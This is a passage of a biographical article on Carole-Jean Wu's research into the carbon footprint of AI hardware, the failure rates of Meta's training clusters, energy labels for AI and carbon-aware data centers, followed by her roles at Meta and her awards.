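Making a 1 cm² chip with 7-nanometer technology takes 1.52 kWh of electricity. On Taiwan's grid, which emits 0.583 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, that electricity adds 0.89 kg to the chip's footprint. The gases add up to 0.35 kg and the materials 0.5 kg. If the yield, the fraction of chips that work, is 80%, each working chip has about 2.2 kg of embodied carbon. Running the factory on wind power would only reduce this to about 1.1 kg, because the emissions from gases and materials would remain.

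The tool counts memory and storage by the gigabyte, and older estimates for these parts can be badly wrong. A published life-cycle analysis of a Dell R740 server put the footprint of its 31 terabytes of flash storage at 3,373 kg, using data for much older memory technology. With data for modern flash, Gupta and colleagues got 583 kg, about a sixth as much. Their model gave only 1,440 kg even with older technology, so the age of the data explains only part of the gap. They estimated 17 kg for the chips in an iPhone 11, compared with 23 kg derived from Apple's report. They treat their figures as a lower bound because *ACT* leaves out the emissions from building the factories and the machines inside them.

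*ACT* can show designers how large a chip needs to be. In one case, an accelerator had to process 30 images a second. The smallest design that could do this had 256 arithmetic units and 16 grams of embodied carbon. The fastest design had 3.3 times as much embodied carbon and was nine times as fast as required. The most energy-efficient design had 1.4 times as much as the smallest.

The tool can also help decide how long to keep hardware. Each year's new phone processors use about a fifth less energy, so an old phone wastes electricity, but making a replacement also emits carbon. Over ten years, keeping each phone for around five years gave the lowest total emissions, up to 1.26 times lower than replacing it every two or three years.

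According to Cornell Tech, where Gupta now works, Meta uses *ACT* in its sustainability reporting. A tutorial planned for 2026 adds uncertainty estimates and a full life-cycle analysis of GPUs, which *Sustainable AI* lacked.

### Trading carbon against speed

A designer who only minimizes carbon may end up with a chip too slow to be useful. *CORDOBA*, whose first author Mariam Elgamal had been an intern with Wu at Meta, deals with this by multiplying total carbon by the time a task takes. The best design has the lowest product. Elgamal and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary chips, each producing the same number of answers from an AI model:

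| Chip | Seconds per answer | Total carbon (kg) | Carbon × time (kg·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5.1 | 25.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| C | 0.25 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.125 | 7.4 | 0.93 |
| E | 0.063 | 14.1 | 0.88 |
| F | 0.031 | 58.5 | 1.8 |

Chip A has the lowest emissions, but few people would choose it, because B is ten times as fast and emits only 2% more. The measure's choice of E is more debatable. E emits nearly twice as much as D but beats it by about 5% on the measure because it is twice as fast. If D is already fast enough for its users, choosing E just adds emissions. When the required speed is known, the approach in *ACT*, which fixes that speed first and then minimizes carbon, seems safer. *CORDOBA* makes more sense when extra speed is valuable, for instance because a data center needs fewer chips if they are faster.

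Elgamal and colleagues found that cutting the processor in a real virtual-reality headset from eight cores to four improved the measure by a factor of 1.25. They accept that carbon accounting "might never be fully accurate" and look for conclusions that hold despite the uncertainty. In one search, they could reject 98% of the accelerator designs without knowing how long the hardware would be in use. *CarbonPATH* (2026) applies a related measure, performance divided by total carbon, to AI systems built from several small chips, a type of design Arunkumar and Wu had studied for GPUs.

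All of these tools keep the software fixed. Wang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Carbon Aware Transformers Through Joint Model-Hardware Optimization*, presented CATransformers, a program that changes the AI model and the chip design together. They tested it on CLIP, a type of model that matches images with text. It removes parts of the model, varies the chip's memory and number of cores, and estimates the accuracy, speed and carbon footprint of each combination. Training every candidate model fully would take too long, so the program trains each one briefly and uses the results to predict which will be most accurate.

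The resulting designs had up to 17% less total carbon than small CLIP models made for phones and similar devices, with comparable accuracy and speed. Minimizing carbon alone makes the chip much slower. For a standard CLIP model, the lowest-carbon chip emitted 0.54 kg and took 18.5 milliseconds per input, while the fastest emitted 0.69 kg and took 5.4 milliseconds.

These totals assume a three-year life, one inference per second, California's grid for use and Taiwan's for manufacturing. Heavier use, or a dirtier grid where the chips run, would make energy efficiency matter more and chip size less. Each chip for the small CLIP models accounts for roughly 0.3 to 0.6 kg of emissions over the three years, so a 17% saving is about 100 grams at most. By comparison, making an iPhone 11 emitted about 60 kg.

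## Director at Meta: research, public positions and honors

Wu became a director at Meta between 2023 and July 2024. *To minimize computing's carbon footprint*, a 2023 HiPEAC interview, introduces her as a research scientist and tech lead at Meta AI. HiPEAC's profile of her, undated but probably from about the same time, calls her a "Research Scientist and Technical Lead Manager". The program for *Scaling AI Sustainably*, her keynote at a USENIX computer-systems conference in July 2024, lists her as a director. Her biography in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) adds that she leads the Systems and Machine Learning Research team, and her homepage still listed her as a director in March 2026. Meta's profile of her gave an outdated title as late as June 2026.

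Meta has since reorganized its AI work. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) covers the origins of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Alexandr Wang runs as chief AI officer. Dawn Song became vice president of AI research in June 2026, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026). It is unclear how these changes affected Wu's team. The latest dated evidence of her at Meta is a paper from April 16, 2026, so her position at the end of the year is uncertain.

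That paper, *AIRA₂*, is about what holds back AI agents that do AI research. Wu is the 22nd of its 25 authors. She also co-authored *LayerSkip* (2024), which makes a language model faster by using its early layers to draft text and the rest to check it, without a second model for drafting. Returning to caches, she and colleagues designed a flash cache with policies suited to AI data for one of Meta's training clusters. It handled more than three times the traffic of an LRU cache and cut the cluster's power demand by 29%.

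### How often does a training run fail?

Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. The GPUs work in step, so if one breaks, they all stop. The job then returns to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, and repeats the work it did after that. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, with Wu as last author, measured how much computing time is lost this way in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024).

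The data covered 4 million jobs and over 150 million GPU-hours across 11 months on two Meta research clusters. The clusters had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs between them, eight to a server. The larger one, RSC-1, had 16,000 and ran all kinds of work, including language models. RSC-2 had 8,000 and ran mostly computer vision.

Most of the jobs were tiny. Over 90% used less than one full server, and together these took less than 10% of GPU time. On RSC-1, jobs with 256 or more GPUs took 66% of it. This is why hardware failures hit only 0.2% of RSC-1's jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of its GPU time. (Most of that time wasn't lost, since a job with checkpoints repeats only its latest stretch.)

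The study's basic measure is the mean time to failure, which is total running time divided by the number of failures. RSC-1 had 6.5 failures per thousand server-days among jobs with more than 128 GPUs, and RSC-2 had 2.34. If each server fails independently, a job on twice as many servers fails twice as often. At RSC-1's rate, this gives:

| GPUs in the job | Servers | Failures per day | Mean time to failure |
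|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.8 | 29 hours |
| 4,096 | 512 | 3.3 | 7 hours |
| 16,384 | 2,048 | 13 | 1.8 hours |
| 131,072 | 16,384 | 106 | 14 minutes |

The last two rows match the projections by Kokolis and colleagues. Their figures for smaller jobs are harder to reconcile. They give 7.9 hours for 1,024 GPUs in one passage and around 10 hours for 4,000 in another, although the larger job should fail about four times as often. The 7.9 hours seems inconsistent with the other figures. They had no jobs close to 131,072 GPUs, so the 14 minutes is an extrapolation from much smaller clusters.

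A second measure, the effective training time ratio, is the share of a job's total time, including time in the queue, in which it makes progress. Suppose a job on 4,096 GPUs takes five minutes to save a checkpoint and five to restart. If it saves too often, it wastes time saving, and if it saves too rarely, it loses more work in each failure. The best interval is roughly

√(2 × time to save ÷ failure rate of the job)

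which is about 66 minutes here. Each failure then costs 33 minutes of work on average, plus the restart, so 3.3 failures a day cost about two hours. Saving takes another hour and a half. The job makes progress for about 85% of the day, ignoring queues. For real runs of 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs on RSC-1, Kokolis and colleagues estimated about 90%.

For 12,000 GPUs the same formula gives only 74%. To reach 90% at that size, Meta would have to cut failures from 6.5 to about 1 per thousand server-days, or save checkpoints in about ten seconds. Saving faster seems much easier, because a program can copy its state in the background while training continues.

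The five-minute figure is the weak point in these estimates. Kokolis and colleagues could not reliably track saving and restart times across the clusters, so they used values that seemed reasonable from their work with research teams.

The recorded failure rate also depends on how thoroughly operators check for faults. Meta's software checks every server every five minutes, and when the team added a new check, the rate often rose because it revealed a fault that had probably been there before. Causes are also hard to identify, since what looks like a network failure may just mean that one GPU is still loading data.

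The most useful result is about "lemon" servers, which repeatedly cause jobs to fail but pass the ordinary checks. The team searched 28 days of history for signs such as repair tickets and earlier job failures, and found 40 lemons, under 2% of each cluster. On RSC-1, they affected 13% of daily jobs. Removing them cut the failure rate of jobs with 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. Kokolis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of over 30% in completed large jobs, which doesn't follow from those figures, since going from 86% to 96% is a rise of about 12%. Researchers had been avoiding servers they suspected, but their suspicions had little to do with which servers failed.

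One job's failures can also disrupt others. A 1,024-GPU job crashed and restarted 35 times, and because it had priority, it interrupted other jobs 548 times. Such interruptions accounted for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures on RSC-1.

### Why efficiency isn't enough

Repeated work also uses electricity, so reliability is part of Wu's case for sustainable AI. She makes that case most fully in *Beyond Efficiency* (Wu, Acun and colleagues, 2024). Wu and her colleagues note that the number of computing instances in the world's data centers rose by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while energy use rose by only about 6%. But between 2017 and 2021, electricity use at Google, Meta and Microsoft at least doubled.

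Wu and her co-authors blame Jevons paradox, as they had in *Sustainable AI*. Meta's Llama models show both the gains in efficiency and the growth in carbon footprint. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on many tasks and used about a 24th of the energy. But Llama 3 70B had more than six times the carbon footprint of Llama 2 70B, mainly because Meta trained it on more text.

This shows that efficiency and use rose together, but not how much of the growth in use came from efficiency. Companies competing over AI might have built bigger models anyway, in which case less efficient hardware would only have raised emissions. Either way, the growth is a problem for Wu's side, because running ten times as many tasks cancels out even a 90% cut in energy per task.

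Besides faster chips, her remedies include cleaner chip factories, hardware that owners can repair or upgrade piece by piece, and cleaner electricity. None of them limits how much computing a company does. Wu, Acun and colleagues (2024) call AI "this century's most important technology" in *Scaling AI Sustainably*, an article in the National Academy of Engineering's magazine that shares its main title with the keynote. They take AI's growth as given and ask how to make it cleaner.

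They also argue that AI can help cut emissions. Grids waste 5–15% of renewable energy because it arrives when nobody can use it, and AI could predict when and where this will happen. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how much this would reduce emissions, so the reduction can't be compared with AI's own emissions.

### Labels for AI

In the 2023 interview with HiPEAC, Wu said she wanted carbon to become "a standard metric" for every piece of technology. Research papers would carry a climate impact statement, and computing equipment would come with information about how green it is. Some developers already publish such figures, including Meta for Llama 2 and Hugging Face for BLOOM.

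It must be clear which emissions a label like this covers. In the interview, Wu gave the example of a translation model whose training emitted 45 tonnes of CO2. Inference and hardware manufacturing brought the total to about 180 tonnes, so a label covering only training would show about a quarter of the footprint. It would also leave out the dozens or hundreds of trial runs that come before a final model. Wu and colleagues therefore called for a common carbon accounting standard for AI.

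Wu also co-wrote a *Nature* article with Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and five others, *Light bulbs have energy ratings — so why can't AI chatbots?* In February 2025, Salesforce launched a rating scheme of this kind, the AI Energy Score, with Hugging Face, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University, according to Smart Energy Decisions' *Salesforce Joins Partners to Launch AI Energy Score* (2025). Meta wasn't among these partners.

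The scheme gives models one to five stars for the energy they use on a particular task. Hugging Face explains that the stars compare a model with the others on the list at the time and are recalculated with every update. A five-star model can therefore lose stars even though its figure in watt-hours stays the same.

The star ratings also don't compare energy use between different tasks. Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* reports that, across tasks and models, the highest energy need on the scheme's dashboard is about 62,000 times the lowest. A five-star image generator could easily use more energy than a one-star program that sorts text. A rating per task can't cap total emissions. If a new model halves the energy per request but people make three times as many requests, energy use rises by 50%.

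As far as Wu has answered this, she argues that nobody can reduce what they can't measure. This is a fair defense of labels as a first step, since a buyer can't choose the more efficient of two chatbots without knowing which one it is. But by her own account of Jevons paradox, the savings could then lead to more use.

### Data centers that follow the grid

Wu has also proposed that data centers adjust their work to the supply of electricity. *Carbon Explorer* estimated the benefits of delaying jobs, and her later articles focus more on software. Developers would mark which parts of a program can wait, and a service could switch off optional features when power is scarce or dirty. At the end of 2024, software did not yet support this flexibility.

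Companies can't shift some computing to times or places with more renewable energy. Users won't wait for an answer until solar power is available, and data-protection law may stop a company from sending training data to a region with more wind power.

Knowing when electricity is clean is also harder than it sounds. Suppose that at noon a grid gets half its power from solar, counted as zero emissions, and half from gas, which emits 490 grams of CO2 per kWh. The average is 245 grams per kWh. If a data center starts an extra job and a gas plant has to produce more, the extra power emits 490 grams per kWh. If the grid was about to throw away surplus solar power instead, the extra power emits almost nothing. An operator who looks only at the average can't tell these cases apart, because it is the same in both.

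Wu and colleagues compared the two measures for 2022 on California's grid and on PJM, a large grid in the eastern US. The marginal rate, which applies to the plant that supplies the extra power, was higher than the average rate on both grids, and in California it also varied more. They left open which rate data centers should use to schedule their work. This is a serious gap because the two rates can lead to opposite decisions.

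Wu helped plan a National Academies workshop on AI's electricity use and emissions, held in November 2024. Benjamin Lee of the University of Pennsylvania, a co-author of *Carbon Explorer*, chaired the six-member planning committee. Wu was the only member listed as working at a technology company. The speakers included Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, and campaigners from Virginia, where data centers have become a local political issue. Google, IBM and Microsoft helped pay for the event, as did a fund of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive and his wife. The National Academies note that the committee doesn't endorse participants' statements, so the proceedings aren't evidence of Wu's own views.

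### Working for a growing company

Wu makes these arguments while working at a company that is rapidly building data centers. In January 2026, Meta (2026) described its plans for "data centers, energy systems, and global connectivity at an unprecedented scale". MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) mentions a three-year plan to spend over $600 billion in the US.

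In the HiPEAC interview, Wu said that 100% renewable energy supports Meta's data centers, but that efficiency is still crucial. However, her own group had shown that a data center can match its annual energy use with renewable power and still run on gas at night. Renewable power also does not reduce emissions from construction and hardware. Their share of Meta's Scope 3 emissions rose from 41% in 2019 to over 60% in 2022, the last year covered in *Beyond Efficiency*, before most of the current expansion.

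Her job gives her some influence over these emissions. Meta has started a carbon dataset for the hundreds of millions of components in its data centers, which should help it choose hardware with less embodied carbon. Wu does not say whether Meta should build less in these articles and talks. They mention artificial general intelligence as a goal of the industry but contain no statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

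### The Wilkes Award and other honors

In 2025 Wu won the Maurice Wilkes Award, which Georgia Tech (2026) calls one of computer architecture's highest honors for mid-career researchers. SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gives the award, which is named after a British computing pioneer and carries a $2,500 prize.

Candidates must have started their careers, counting graduate school, no more than 20 years before the award, so the cutoff for 2025 was January 2005. According to ACM SIGARCH, a committee of three proposes one to three names, and the group's executive committee and board vote on them. Wu received the award "For pioneering computer architecture research to enable efficient, scalable, and sustainable machine learning". Her citation is broader than many earlier ones, which name a single technique. David Brooks won in 2012 for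 work on power and energy efficiency. The 2026 winner, Tushar Krishna of Georgia Tech, also works on AI systems.

Wu's early-career awards include Science Foundation Arizona's Bisgrove award in 2013, and the NSF CAREER grant and IEEE Young Engineer of the Year award in 2017. Facebook gave her an AI infrastructure mentorship award in 2019. In 2020 she received an honorable mention for the Computing Research Association's Anita Borg Early Career Award.

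Most of her paper prizes are for work she did at Facebook and Meta. The magazine *IEEE Micro*, which selects the best architecture papers of each year, chose *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, *Chasing Carbon* and *ACT* as Top Picks and gave honorable mentions to four others, including *DeepRecSys* and *Carbon Explorer*. The MLPerf paper is also one of 98 papers, out of 1,077, in a retrospective of the International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA) for 1996 to 2020. *CORDOBA* received an honorable mention for best paper at the High-Performance Computer Architecture conference (HPCA) in 2025. A 2018 paper on heat in portable devices and a 2019 paper on improving GPU code automatically, both from her years in Arizona, won best-paper awards. SHiP isn't on her list of honors, though other researchers were still comparing new cache policies with it a decade later.

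She is in the halls of fame of ISCA, HPCA and the IEEE International Symposium on Workload Characterization (IISWC), which recognize people who have published there often. She chaired IISWC's program in 2018 and co-chaired the program of MLSys, the main conference on machine-learning systems, in 2022. She edited an *IEEE Micro* special issue on environmentally sustainable computing, and since 2023 she has helped steer HotCarbon, a workshop on the same subject. In 2024 she joined CARES, a committee that supports people who face harassment or discrimination at architecture conferences.
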